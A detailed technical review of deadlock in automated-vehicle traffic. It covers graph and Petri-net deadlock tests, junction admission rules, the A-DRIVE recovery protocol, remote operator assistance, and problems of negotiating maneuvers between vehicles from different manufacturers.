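Scheduling 100 vehicles took about one second on a notebook computer. The worst-case running time grows slightly faster than the square of the number of arrows. Doubling the number of vehicles roughly quadruples the number of arrows, so the calculation could take about sixteen times as long. One second is acceptable for a single junction, which rarely has more than 100 vehicles nearby, but the method would not scale easily to a whole district.

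Lin and colleagues simulated a four-way junction with one incoming lane on each side. With one vehicle every 10 seconds in each lane, every method did as well as an imaginary junction with bridges, where vehicles are delayed only by others in their own lane. In heavier traffic, delays rose quickly under first come, first served, and the graph-based scheduler always did better than that method. In a few of the busiest cases, a priority-based method that updated its order every second had a lower average delay than the graph-based scheduler, which minimizes the time until the last vehicle leaves rather than the average delay.

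### The same test as a Petri net

Lin and colleagues also express the test as a Petri net, a diagram in which places hold tokens and transitions represent events. An event can happen only if each of its input places holds a token. When it happens, it removes one token from each input place and adds one to each output place.

For the three cars, the important places record that a car has left a zone:

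| Next move | Token it needs | Token the car supplies later |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves zone 1 for zone 3 | C has left zone 3 | A has left zone 1 |
| B enters zone 1 | A has left zone 1 | B has left zone 2 |
| C enters zone 2 | B has left zone 2 | C has left zone 3 |

All three places are empty, and each can receive a token only after another has. In a student presentation about the paper, Shenai and Kabeer (2020) explain that, in general, a schedule has a deadlock exactly when at least one of these places never receives a token. They programmed both tests successfully but could not get the scheduling algorithm to work, and they noted that the paper leaves out a step.

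For a simple yes-or-no test, the two methods are equivalent. Petri nets are more useful when the model needs more detail. Tsou, Lin and Jiang (2022) use "colored" tokens, which carry information about individual vehicles, and add timing to the net. They then design policies that prevent deadlock at the junction. *Intersection traffic deadlock formation and its probability* (2022) uses a Petri net to study how likely a deadlock is and how soon it forms. Deadlocks form sooner when bad weather reduces the rate at which vehicles can cross.

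### Why vehicle length and exit space matter

Suppose there are 8 meters of free road between zones 1 and 3. If A is a 5-meter car, it can wait there and leave zone 1 free for B. If A is a 12-meter bus, its rear is still in zone 1 and B cannot enter, so the same schedule causes a deadlock.

The model can include the waiting space as an additional zone for vehicles that fit inside it. A's move from zone 1 to zone 3 then becomes two moves, and the main chain in the resource conflict graph no longer closes:

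A from 1 to the waiting space → B from 1 to 2 → C from 2 to 3 → A from the waiting space to 3

The resource conflict graph also leaves out exits. It contains only moves between zones, so it has no node for a vehicle leaving its last zone, and the test treats every exit as clear. If a queue on the exit road stops a vehicle with its rear still in the junction, the test cannot detect the problem. The first stretch of each exit road has to be a zone too, and a vehicle must not count as having left the junction until its whole length is clear.

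### When cars depart from the schedule

Even a complete model tests only the planned order. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Based Deadlock Analysis and Prevention for Robust Intersection Management*, point out that vehicles may not follow an intersection controller's instructions, because the controller does not drive them. In the four-car crossing, for example, a schedule may admit three cars and hold back the fourth. If the fourth sets off too early, it completes the circular wait. The paper proposes a scheduler that prefers orders in which such timing errors are less likely to cause deadlock. In the experiments, it made the schedules much more robust while keeping a good balance with traffic performance.

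Cars can reduce this risk by waiting until the previous car has left a zone instead of entering at a set time, but they then depend on learning that it has left. *Design and Analysis of Delay-Tolerant Intelligent Intersection Management* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2019) proves that its protocol for multi-lane junctions avoids deadlock and lets every vehicle through despite message delays.

Huang (2025), in *Analysis of Vehicle-to-Vehicle Protocol Design for Distributed Intersection Management*, simulated cars that each build the timing conflict graph themselves. Every car has the others' paths and earliest arrival times from the start. In each shared zone, the car with the earlier arrival time goes first, and this order cannot produce a loop. A car enters a zone only after messages confirm that every car ahead of it has finished there.

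With about 1.2 cars arriving per second, the average delay was 49.7 seconds when the junction had four zones and 17.7 seconds when it had sixteen. The system kept working with up to 55% of messages lost, but at about 60% some cars began to stall permanently. In these runs, a car stopped broadcasting 2 seconds after leaving the junction, so another car that missed all of the first car's final messages would never learn that the zone was free.

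At ten messages a second, a car sends about 20 final messages. At 60% loss, the probability of losing all of them is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. At 75% loss, it is about 1 in 315. But 70 cars form 2,415 pairs, and losing all 20 messages in just one pair is enough to stall a car, which helps explain why failures rose so steeply. These stalls are not deadlocks, because the stalled car is waiting for one that has already driven away. A camera that detected the empty zone could end the wait.

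### Loops across several junctions

A circular wait can also run through several junctions, each of which is free of deadlock on its own. Picture four single-lane roads around a city block, with traffic driving clockwise. All four roads are full, and the first car on each wants to turn right into the next:

west road → north road → east road → south road → west road

Here each arrow means that the first car on one road is waiting for space on the next. Each junction's schedule contains only one car waiting for its exit to clear, so a local test misses the loop, which appears only in a graph that covers all four junctions.

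*Experiences with a simplified microsimulation for the Dallas/Fort Worth area* describes this pattern in a simulated road network, where a small loop of full roads blocked traffic arriving from every direction. According to the paper, this does not happen in its strict form on real roads, because drivers pull into the oncoming lane to get past or choose a different route. An automated car that will not cross a lane marking may be unable to use the oncoming lane this way.

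A queue that reaches back into a junction also delays traffic on other routes. In the model of *Link-Based Multimodal Traffic Dynamics Model in Continuous-Time Framework* (2026), vehicles that cannot fit onto a congested exit road stay in the junction, and no cars or trams on conflicting routes may enter until those vehicles move on. A tram can therefore miss its timetable because of a queue on a road it does not use.

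Traffic simulations can hide such deadlocks. *On Constant Distance Spacing Policies for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2019) uses the simulator SUMO, which can "teleport" a vehicle past an obstruction after a set waiting time. The study set that time to three full traffic-light cycles for gridlocks. Teleporting imitates drivers who eventually find a way around, but it can also keep simulated traffic moving after a deadlock. To show that no deadlock occurred, researchers would have to report how often the simulator teleported vehicles.

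### Rules for admitting cars

The simplest protection is to let a car enter a junction only if its exit road has room for the whole car. If an exit road is 60 meters long and each standing car needs 7.5 meters, including the gap in front, the road holds eight cars. When six are already there and two more are crossing toward it, the manager has to treat the road as full, even though it still has two empty spaces.

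This rule removes hold and wait inside the junction, because no car stops there while waiting for an exit. Traffic on other routes can keep crossing. But the four full roads around the block stay blocked, because the first car on each now waits at its line for space on the next road. According to the 2019 cruise-control study, blocked turns at four junctions at once can cause a standstill that outlasts the following light cycles, even if cars keep the junctions clear.

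Preventing this requires limiting the number of cars in the whole loop. The four roads together hold 32 cars. If cars from outside may join only when the loop contains 30 or fewer, at least one space always remains. The car behind that space moves into it and leaves a space behind it for the next car, so the cars keep moving around the block until they reach their exits.

Cai and colleagues' stricter sparse-traffic condition requires the entire network to hold fewer than *M* − 1 cars, where *M* is the number of cells in its smallest loop. This makes their liveness proof manageable but excludes ordinary city traffic, because a single block would set the limit for the whole city. Separate limits for each loop would admit far more cars, but loops in a street grid overlap, so a car entering one road may take the last space in several of them.

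Railways face a similar problem, and *A Place-Timed Petri Net-Based Method to Avoid Deadlock and Conflict* adapts the Banker's algorithm, a classic method from computing, to solve it. The method authorizes a move only if all the trains could still finish in some order afterward. It can refuse a move that would not have led to deadlock. It suits railways because a control center authorizes every train and knows its route. Road traffic would need a similar authority across many junctions, and new checks whenever a car changed its route.

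### Recent proofs and what they assume

Graph tests check a crossing order after it has been chosen. Some recent work instead designs the rules for accelerating and braking so that vehicles cannot remain at a standstill. Much of it uses control barrier functions, which limit a vehicle's acceleration whenever the planned value would lead to an unsafe state.

*Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Deshpande and Jankovic, 2025) applies this method to highway merging without a fixed order or priority. Each vehicle negotiates with the others and corrects its predictions when they disagree. A standstill is unstable, so any small difference between the vehicles grows until one goes first, which prevents gridlock. In simulations with random variations, traffic flowed better and used less energy than under a first-in, first-out rule.

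However, instability does not guarantee a quick decision. If a difference of 1 centimeter doubled every second, it would take about 9 seconds to reach 5 meters. The argument also depends on how the other vehicles respond, since a car with different software might brake in a way that cancels out the difference.

*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) derives conditions under which a complete standstill cannot occur. Its controller allows only one robot at a time into a circle around the crossing point. The circle's radius depends on the robots' stopping distances. A "yielding matrix" sets how strongly each robot should give way to each of the others. If two robots have different values, the controller slows one of them before they get close, without fixing the crossing order in advance.

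The proof covers identical warehouse robots in straight corridors, with a central controller that knows all their positions and speeds. It defines deadlock as a standstill in which no robot has yet cleared the crossing, so ruling out deadlock does not guarantee that every robot eventually gets through.

*Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (2026) notes that some earlier escape maneuvers have proofs only for groups of two or three robots, and that guarantees become harder to give when robots join or leave the group. Vehicles constantly join and leave the group at a road junction.

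Levinson, Ramezani and a co-author (2025) use no radio, so their algorithm does not depend on reliable messages. Each vehicle observes the others with its own sensors, and the algorithm combines a priority function with a changing graph of which vehicle is acquiring which piece of road. The vehicles still have to run the same algorithm and draw compatible conclusions from what they observe.

Tests of complete driving systems show how much these assumptions matter. *STCLocker* (2025) describes a tool that searches simulated traffic for deadlocks, in which several automated vehicles block each other. The tool found them even among vehicles that could communicate and cooperate. In one case, two cars running OpenCDA, a cooperative driving framework, met at a highway merge. Each hesitated because of the other, so neither went first.

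## Detecting a deadlock and backing out of it

Deadlock prevention can fail when messages are lost, cars are out of place or drivers ignore the schedule, so vehicles also need a way out of a deadlock. Aoki and Rajkumar designed A-DRIVE for this purpose. Without a manager, cars that use it detect that they are blocking each other, work out which should give way, and have that car reverse if necessary.

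### Five ways to get stuck

Aoki and Rajkumar describe five scenarios. In the simplest, cars wait at a junction because each has ranked itself below the others. No car is blocking another, so the deadlock ends as soon as one drives off.

In three others, a car has stopped too far forward and blocks oncoming traffic while it waits. In two of these, the car overshoots a stop line because of a control or positioning error. In the third, the map has no stop line, so the car calculates a virtual one. That line may leave room for an oncoming car but not for a truck, in which case the waiting car has to recalculate the line and back up.

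In the last scenario, two cars face each other on a single-track road. Each entered before it could detect the other, and one now has to return to a passing place, a wider spot where two vehicles fit side by side.

Aoki and Rajkumar attribute the head-on meeting to a road section longer than the range of the cars' sensors or radios, and the other four deadlocks to system failures, which can affect a car's control, communication, positioning or clock. The truck is a borderline case because a car can place its virtual line correctly for the traffic it knows about and still block a larger vehicle.

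### Recognizing a deadlock

Under A-DRIVE, a car is always in one of six states:

| State | Situation |
|---|---|
| Not around intersection | The car is not near a junction or shared road section |
| Approach | It is driving toward one |
| Wait | It has stopped at its line |
| Crossing | It is inside the junction or shared section |
| In deadlock | It has detected that it is part of a deadlock |
| Yielding | It has decided to give way and back up |

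Cars that are waiting or crossing keep checking for deadlock. They work out other vehicles' paths from the map and get those vehicles' positions and states from sensors and radio messages. They also track how long they have been waiting.

Waiting time alone is a poor test for deadlock, as *STCLocker* shows. Its detector looks for loops in a wait-for graph, where an arrow runs from one car to another if the first has been nearly motionless for 5 seconds and the two cars' predicted paths overlapped in space and time just before it stopped. Human reviewers confirmed 68% of the deadlocks it reported among cars running Roach, a driving system trained by trial and error, and 40% among cars running OpenCDA. They confirmed only 46% and 20% of those reported by a simple timer.

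By the reviewers' counts, the two systems were almost equally prone to deadlock. Each system drove on four road layouts for two hours per layout. Over all four, the reviewers confirmed an average total of 46.4 deadlocks with Roach and 48.2 with OpenCDA. The detector had reported 65.4 and 122.8, which without the reviews would suggest that OpenCDA's radio cooperation made deadlocks more common.

False alarms matter more on the road than in a test, because a car might reverse away from a delivery van that was about to leave. A detector in a real car would probably also make more mistakes than this one, which received exact vehicle positions from the simulator.

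### Which car gives way

Each car reports whether it believes it is inside the junction or shared section. A-DRIVE then applies three rules:

1. Cars that report being inside have priority over cars that report being outside.
2. If the cars blocking each other all report being inside, the one with the highest yielding cost has priority.
3. If they all report being outside, they draw random numbers.

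The first rule often penalizes a car that has overshot its line. If the car overshot because of a positioning error, it still reports being outside. The oncoming car it is blocking reports being inside and gets priority, so the car that overshot has to back up. If its brakes were at fault and its position estimate is correct, both cars report being inside and priority depends on the yielding cost.

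This cost estimates how hard it would be for a car to get out of the way:

yielding cost = *s* × distance to a passing place + *t* × number of followers

If there is no passing place, the distance is measured to the entrance of the shared section. The car counts its followers from the status messages it receives. The factors *s* and *t* set the relative importance of the distance and the number of followers, but Aoki and Rajkumar give no values for them.

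Suppose *s* is 1 per meter and *t* is 20, so each follower counts as much as 20 meters of reversing. Car A is 60 meters from a passing place and has two followers, so its cost is 60 + 40 = 100. Car B is 20 meters from a passing place and has no followers, so its cost is only 20, and it reverses.

Followers should have a large weight because a queue has to back out from the rear, so car A can reverse only after both of its followers have made room. The three cars also need 22.5 meters of space, at 7.5 meters each, while a passing place may have room for only one.

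A large weight can still give odd results. Suppose a car with two followers has rolled 1 meter past its line, and an oncoming car without followers is 10 meters into the shared section. If both cars know their positions, the first car's cost is 41 and the oncoming car's is 10. The oncoming car therefore has to reverse 10 meters, although the first could clear the way by moving back 1 meter.

The formula also ignores how long a car has waited. A lone car that keeps meeting queues could have the lower cost every time, so it would keep reversing and never get past the entrance. Adding a term for waiting time would fix this, but it would sometimes make a whole queue reverse for one car.

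### Negotiating without radio

Cars running A-DRIVE use the optional part of the Basic Safety Message to send their state, their estimate of whether they are inside, their yielding cost, a random number and a flag. The flag is 1 if a vehicle without a working radio is involved. When one car sets the flag to 1, its neighbors do the same, and all of them switch to a version of the protocol that relies on their sensors.

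A car whose messages repeatedly fail to arrive also counts as unconnected. The switch should work even if the radio link has failed in only one direction. If car B receives nothing from car A, car B sets its flag, and car A detects the change from car B's messages. If the link has failed in both directions, each car treats the other as unconnected.

Without radio, a car expresses its cost through how long it waits before reversing:

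waiting time = *a* × yielding cost + random time

The car that can get out of the way most easily reverses first, and the other sees the road clear and drives on. Because a car's sensors cannot reliably count the vehicles behind it, followers count only as present or absent. With *a* at 0.1 seconds, the earlier example becomes:

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to a passing place | 60 meters | 20 meters |
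| Followers | 2 | 0 |
| Cost with radio | 100 | 20 |
| Cost without radio | 80 | 20 |
| Wait before the random time | 8 seconds | 2 seconds |

Car B still reverses in this case, but counting followers only as present or absent can change which car reverses in others. Suppose one car has five followers and is 60 meters from a passing place, while the other has one follower and is 70 meters from a passing place. With radio, their totals are 160 and 90, so the car with one follower reverses. Without radio, the totals are 80 and 90, so the car with five followers has to reverse first.

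The cars also have to use the same value of *a* to calculate their waits. If car B's manufacturer sets *a* to 0.5 seconds, car B waits 10 seconds instead of 2. Car A then starts to reverse after 8 seconds, although it has farther to go and two cars behind it. Neither car has malfunctioned, and neither can detect that the other uses a different value.

The random time breaks ties. If it can be up to 6 seconds, it cannot reverse the order of the 8-second and 2-second waits. But if two cars have equal costs, each needs a second to notice that the other has started to move, and the random times are evenly spread over those 6 seconds, both cars start to reverse in about 31% of cases. They may then find the road clear and drive in again. A wider range makes this less likely, but it lengthens the wait and can make the wrong car reverse first.

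Human drivers do not follow the formula. If a driver stays put for longer than the automated car's waiting time, the automated car always backs up, even if it has to reverse 60 meters and the driver has a passing place directly behind.

### What the simulation tested

Aoki and Rajkumar simulated a two-lane road with one lane closed for construction, which left a single-track section 10 to 100 meters long. Between 200 and 800 vehicles an hour arrived from each direction at random intervals. The researchers measured delays over the last 20 minutes of each 30-minute run. When a car lost messages, it switched to the sensor-based version.

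The evaluation compared A-DRIVE with one other protocol, which always gave priority to the same direction. Under that rule, a car from the other direction had to reverse even if it had almost reached the end of the single-track section. In light traffic the two protocols performed similarly. In heavier traffic and on longer sections, A-DRIVE caused less delay, because cars from the low-priority direction no longer had to back out repeatedly.

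The benefit on a real road is hard to judge because Aoki and Rajkumar present the delays only as graphs and chose an unusually wasteful rule for comparison. They did not compare A-DRIVE with a reservation scheme that keeps cars out until the section is free.

The simulated radios had a range of 400 meters, so such a scheme would have been possible. A car at one end of a 100-meter section could receive messages from cars up to 300 meters beyond the other end. The simulation therefore did not test a road too long for radio contact, one of the two causes of deadlock that A-DRIVE is meant to handle.

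Aoki and Rajkumar also assume that passing places do not become a bottleneck, and leave the case of limited space to later work. At 800 vehicles an hour, a car arrives from each direction every 4.5 seconds on average. Reversing 40 meters at 2 meters per second takes 20 seconds, during which about four more cars arrive behind the one backing up. A car that had no followers when it agreed to reverse may therefore be blocked.

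### Breaking the loop before cars stop

Cars that detect a deadlock early enough may not have to reverse. *Cooperative Driving of Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) Rules*, by Khayatian, Mehrabian and colleagues, describes a method in which each car broadcasts its future path and works out which vehicles it would have to yield to. The cars then exchange these partial wait-for graphs, combine them and search for loops.

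If there is a loop, the car with the earliest average arrival time at its conflict zones becomes the leader and gets priority in all of them. If cars tie, the one with the lowest identification number leads. The cars repeat this until no loops remain. Because they cannot change speed instantly, they may detect the same loop again a tenth of a second later, but they will choose the same leader because it keeps its speed while the others slow down.

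In a simulation, four cars approached a crossing at the same speed and distance, all planning to turn left. Without this procedure, they stopped and waited forever. When they used it, they slowed briefly and were all back at 10 meters per second after about 7 seconds.

The method depends on cars having the same graph. Each conflict appears in the partial graphs of both cars involved, so in a loop of four, a car can miss one neighbor's message and still find the loop. If it misses the messages from two adjacent cars, it lacks the arrow between them, so it can't find the loop. Khayatian and colleagues leave communication failures and false reports to future work, while A-DRIVE has a version that works without radio.

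*Deadlock detection, cooperative avoidance and recovery protocol for mixed autonomous vehicles* (2024) describes a method for detecting deadlocks early and recovering from them, in traffic that includes human drivers and on roads without fixed lanes. In simulation, the method detected deadlocks 13 seconds before they occurred. If one formed anyway, the automated vehicles took other routes or moved backward and then forward, which cleared the deadlock in about 6 seconds. Avoidance raised the number of vehicles getting through by 35.7%, and recovery added another 18%. At 2 meters per second, a car can reverse only 12 meters in 6 seconds, so these results provide little evidence about long single-track roads.

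### Finding a place to pull in

A-DRIVE makes a car reverse to a passing place, and its simulated cars backed up along the path they had taken. On a residential street, the only space may be an irregular gap between parked cars. *Scene Modeling of Autonomous Vehicles Avoiding Stationary and Moving Vehicles* (Zhang, Guang and colleagues, 2024) presents a planner that finds such gaps without radio.

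The planner first works out the strip of road each of the two vehicles would cover if it kept as close as possible to its own side and the cars parked there. The vehicles can pass wherever these strips do not overlap. The planner then chooses a gap based on both vehicles' positions and speeds. If possible, the car drives forward into the gap and waits. If the gap is too short for that, the car backs in, or cuts in quickly at an angle if there is no time to back in. It backs in further if the oncoming driver leaves too little room.

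The planner also favors the gap it has already chosen, so that small prediction errors do not make the car move back and forth. When there were two possible gaps, it changed its decision 7% of the time, compared with 24% for an earlier planner designed for narrow roads.

Zhang and colleagues simulated model-sized vehicles on four road layouts, 25 times each. With their planner, the car got through without a collision in 88–96% of runs, compared with 68–88% for the earlier narrow-road planner and 4–80% for a general-purpose one. Even the best planner failed at least once on every layout, which is far too often for a real street.

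The oncoming vehicles replayed recordings of drivers who had passed each other smoothly, and they did not react to the car using the planner. This is a demanding test of collision avoidance, but it cannot show what happens when both vehicles use the planner. Two such cars might each back into a gap to let the other pass, so they would still need a tie-break.

### Learned recovery

Some researchers use a trained model to choose how to break a deadlock. In *Foundation Models to the Rescue* (2024), connected robots drive with ordinary control software until they detect a deadlock. The system then gives a general-purpose AI model a description of the task, the robots and the obstacles around them. The model selects one robot as leader and lists points for it to drive through, and the other robots follow the leader.

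*LLMDR* (2025) uses a language model to find deadlocks in robots' planned routes and resolve them. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) instead has robots learn from trial and error.

A model that can interpret an unfamiliar scene could help in situations that fixed rules do not cover, such as a fallen tree blocking the nearest passing place. Robots in a warehouse can share one planner, but cars from different companies usually do not. If each car used its own model, the models might select different leaders. The cars would have to agree in advance on which model's output to follow, and each car would still have to check that the path suggested for it was safe.

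### Asking a human for help

If the cars cannot resolve a deadlock themselves, they can ask a person at a remote operations center for help. Several companies described how this works in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. According to Aurora (2026), its staff can only advise its driverless trucks, not steer, brake or accelerate them. According to Zoox's letter, its staff can similarly suggest a path to a robotaxi, which decides whether to take it.

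Waymo also says in its letter that its staff only give advice, usually within seconds of a request. In one example, a car backed up to make space and then followed an agent's suggestion to rejoin the road. Waymo has a separate tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a high-speed road at 2 mph. The tool only moves the car forward, and nobody had used it outside training when Waymo wrote the letter.

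Tesla gives its operators more control. According to its letter, they can nudge a car a short distance forward or backward. As a last resort, they can take direct control of a car moving at no more than 2 mph and drive it at up to 10 mph. This added control could resolve a deadlock that advice cannot, but it makes the car's safety depend more on the operator and the data link.

Even advice carries some risk. Senator Markey's office found that every company claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous suggestions, but that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident cast doubt on that claim.

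Remote help also takes longer when many cars need it at once. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles (Waymo, 2026). If 700 cars asked for help together and each request took 30 seconds, the last car would wait five minutes. The fleet has since grown to 4,488, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo could not handle the number of requests during a San Francisco power outage in December 2025.

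More staff would not be enough if they handled each car separately. Suppose two cars meet head-on, with two more queued behind one of them, and all four ask for help. If the agents decide that the queue should back out, its last car has to move first. An agent who starts with the front car can only suggest a path that the car behind is blocking. Smith makes this point in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* about robotaxis that blocked each other during the outage, and argues that clearing them may require freeing particular vehicles first.

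A single company could give one agent control of the whole group. That is harder when the cars belong to different fleets, and the letters from Tesla, Waymo and Zoox mention no channel between their operators and other companies' operators.

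## Negotiating across manufacturers

Nearly all published negotiation protocols assume that every car follows the same one. On a public road, the car in the next lane will often come from another manufacturer, which has chosen its own radio, map supplier, safety margins and rules for when to help. In its maneuver coordination study, ETSI asks how to ensure that two vehicles exchanging proposals support the same use case and carry it out the same way, but leaves the question open.

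### What has to match

Two cars can fail to cooperate because of a mismatch at any of several levels:

| What each maker chooses | Example of a mismatch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Radio technology | One car has a Wi-Fi-based radio, the other a cellular one | Neither receives the other's messages |
| Message standard and version | One car sends a newer version of a request | The other discards or misreads it |
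| Map | One map counts the hard shoulder as a lane | The request seems to concern a different lane |
| Safety margin | One car opens a gap that the other considers too short | The cars agree, but nobody changes lanes |
| Meaning of an acceptance | One car means "I currently plan to make room", the other understands a promise | One car relies on a commitment that does not exist |
| Supported maneuvers | One car can open a gap but cannot reverse for another vehicle | Some requests never succeed |

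A mismatch in radio technology does little harm, because the cars treat each other as unconnected. The worst mismatches appear only after the cars seem to have agreed on a maneuver.

Vehicles use two families of radio. One derives from Wi-Fi and is called ITS-G5 in Europe and DSRC in the United States. The other is cellular V2X, which uses mobile phone technology to transmit directly between cars and has an LTE version and a newer 5G version. A receiver built for the Wi-Fi-based, LTE or 5G type cannot decode the other two, even on the same frequency. ETSI designed its maneuver service to work with any suitable radio, but only the message content is independent of the radio technology. The cars still need a radio in common, or a roadside unit that receives each message and repeats it in the other format.

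Different versions of one standard can also be incompatible, because V2X messages pack their fields together without separators to save airtime. Suppose a message begins with the number of trajectories it contains. A version that allows up to 16 needs four bits for this number, and a later version that allows 32 needs five. An older receiver would read four bits, take the fifth as the start of the next field, and misread the rest of the message. Standards can avoid this by marking where later versions may add fields, so that older receivers can skip the added fields.

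Mismatched safety margins are harder to detect. Suppose two 5-meter cars are driving at 30 meters per second (108 km/h). The cooperating car leaves one second of space in front of and behind the requesting car, so it opens a gap of 30 + 5 + 30 = 65 meters. The requesting car requires 1.5 seconds on each side, or 95 meters. In the lane-change protocol of Molina-Masegosa and colleagues, the cooperating car slows by only 2 meters per second, so opening the missing 30 meters would take another 15 seconds, but the longest possible maneuver lasts 8 seconds. These two models would time out whenever the cooperating car had to brake to open the gap, although each might cooperate well with cars of its own make.

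A requested trajectory does not specify the gap the sender wants around it, so the message would need a separate field for that. Deadlock recovery has a similar weakness, because the wrong car can end up reversing if the cars have different waiting times.

ETSI suggests that cars could use status messages to list their assistance systems, such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, and show which are active. This would help a requesting car avoid asking unsuitable partners, but a car with both systems might still not support a particular maneuver.

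Incompatibility matters most while few cars are equipped. If 30% of cars can negotiate and all are compatible, two randomly chosen cars can negotiate with each other 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If the equipped cars are split equally among three incompatible systems, this falls to 3%. An equipped car that can ask either of two neighbors has a 51% chance of finding a compatible one if all equipped cars are compatible, but 19% if they are split among the three systems.

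### What is on the road in 2026

Cars in regular use exchange mainly status messages and hazard warnings, and the radio depends on the region.

In Europe, Volkswagen has fitted Wi-Fi-based radios to many of its cars since the eighth-generation Golf of 2019. The European Commission tried to make that technology the common basis, but member states rejected the rule in 2019, so both families of radio remain possible. ETSI's specification for the messages cars would use to negotiate maneuvers was still in progress in January 2026, according to *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios*.

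The United States has a published maneuver standard, SAE J3186, but no requirement to use it. The federal road safety agency withdrew its proposal to require vehicle-to-vehicle radios in 2023. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission adopted final rules that reserve the remaining V2X frequencies for cellular V2X and phase out DSRC.

China chose cellular V2X earlier than the others and reserved frequencies for it in 2018. In 2024 the government selected 20 cities and groups of cities for pilot projects that connect vehicles, roadside equipment and cloud computers. This gives Chinese carmakers a more uniform radio environment. CSAE 157 also gives them a common format for intentions and requests, but it doesn't specify when a car should accept a request.

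Companies also keep their online services apart. 5GAA's *Road traffic operation in a digital age* (2025, updated July 2026), a paper by an association of car and telecommunications companies, describes how each carmaker runs its connected services from its own central computers. Some companies have bilateral agreements to exchange data, and each agreement requires its own technical link. Linking every pair of 10 companies would take 45 links. 5GAA proposes a shared domain that each company would join through a single interface. It would carry traffic information such as roadworks and hazard warnings, so it would not settle how cars negotiate, but it could be a model for how competitors arrange to trust one another.

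### Why cooperation costs are not comparable

ETSI's cooperation cost is relative to the most inconvenience that a car would accept for another vehicle, and each manufacturer sets this limit itself.

Suppose two makers measure cost purely as delay and use the simplest, linear version of the scale. Maker A's cars accept up to 5 seconds of delay to help others, and maker B's accept up to 20. The same 4-second delay then gets two opposite scores:

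- Maker A: 2 × 4/5 − 1 = 0.6
- Maker B: 2 × 4/20 − 1 = −0.6

Car A therefore appears to need help and car B appears able to offer some, although both are losing 4 seconds.

The difference also distorts the choice between competing requests, because a cooperating vehicle compares how much each request would lower the sender's cost. Suppose help would cut car A's delay from 4 seconds to 2, and car B's from 10 seconds to 4:

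| | Delay without help | Delay with help | Time saved | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A (limit 5 s) | 4 s | 2 s | 2 s | 0.8 |
| Car B (limit 20 s) | 10 s | 4 s | 6 s | 0.6 |

The cooperating vehicle helps car A, even though car B would save three times as much time. On this linear scale, when a manufacturer lowers the limit on what its cars will do for others, those cars' own requests also look more urgent, so the least helpful cars would get the most help even if no one sent a false number.

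Real costs are even harder to compare, because they combine delay with energy use, comfort and risk, and each manufacturer weights these differently. They may be good enough to distinguish a car about to stop at an obstacle from one that would only gain a little speed, but they are a poor basis for choosing between two cars with similar needs.

A standard could replace the abstract score with physical quantities, such as seconds of delay and the hardest braking required. Receivers could then apply their own weights and partly check the figures against what they observe. But a few physical quantities leave out legitimate differences between vehicles. For example, a bus with standing passengers has to brake gently.

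### The advantage of never yielding

A car that yields loses time and usually gets nothing in return. Suppose each favor delays the yielding car by 1 second and saves the requesting car 3 seconds. If all cars ask and yield equally often, each car gains 2 seconds for every favor it receives and every one it gives in turn. A car that asks but never yields gains 3 seconds per favor, so its maker can advertise faster journeys. But if every maker builds its cars this way, no car yields and the time savings disappear.

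A large manufacturer has some reason to make its cars yield, because they often meet each other. If a maker's cars are a share *s* of those asking for help, a policy of always yielding loses its fleet 1 second per favor and saves it 3*s* seconds on average. The fleet therefore saves time overall once *s* exceeds one third, even if no other maker ever yields. However, the maker would do better by yielding only to its own cars. Such separate brand networks would favor the biggest companies and leave a small maker's cars with almost no cars to ask.

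One possible answer is an audit, in which a test authority puts each model through the same situations and records how often it sends requests, how often it accepts them and what costs it reports. The authority could also swap the roles, to check whether a car assigns the same cost to a 4-second delay when it sends the request as when it receives one. But manufacturers can tune software to a known test, so the authority would also need records from ordinary driving. Monteuuis and colleagues suggest a detector for repeated refusals, which could supply some of these records.

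Payments would give makers a direct reason to report costs honestly. In a second-price auction, the car with the highest bid gets the gap and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a gap is worth 10 cents to one car and another car bids 20. If the first car bids 30, it wins but pays 20 cents for something worth 10, so it would have done better to bid 10. The owner of the yielding car could receive the payment. But wealthier people could buy priority on public roads. Each car would also need a payment account, and colluding cars could keep their bids low.

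Credits that nobody can buy would avoid the first problem. A car would earn a credit by yielding and spend one when another car yields to it. But some cars would have fewer chances to earn credits than others, and a car that always joins a main road from a side street would soon run out.

Direct reciprocity, where cars help those that have helped them before, works badly between individual cars because they rarely meet twice. It could work between manufacturers if each kept statistics on the others' fleets. Cars would then have to disclose their manufacturer, which would also make it easier for them to favor their own brand.

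A legal rule may be the most practical answer because it would not require comparing how much a maneuver burdens each car. German traffic law already requires drivers to let others merge alternately where a lane ends. A similar rule could require automated cars to accept a request if doing so needs only gentle braking and delays them by less than, say, 2 seconds. Investigators could check compliance from recorded speeds. The threshold would be crude, and an emergency would justify more help than the law required, but the same rule would apply to every manufacturer's cars, both when they make requests and when they receive them.

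### Trust and changing identities

A digital signature shows that the sender holds a certificate from some authority. The receiving car must also recognize that authority, so competing makers need a common list of trusted authorities. A certificate must also show the sender's permissions if the sender gives instructions that others must obey, or any equipped car could pose as a police vehicle.

A correctly signed message can still contain a false claim. A car can immediately check another's reported position with its own cameras and radar, and it can check a planned trajectory a few seconds later by observing whether the other car follows it. It can't check the other car's internal cost, so a car can exaggerate its need for a gap with little risk of being caught.

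ETSI wants receiving vehicles to detect misbehavior and report it to both the security system and their partners in the maneuver. Such reports are hard to verify between manufacturers, because a position error of a few meters can look like deliberately false data, and an attacker can use one car to file a false report about another. An independent authority would have to collect reports from several makers' cars before it revoked a certificate.

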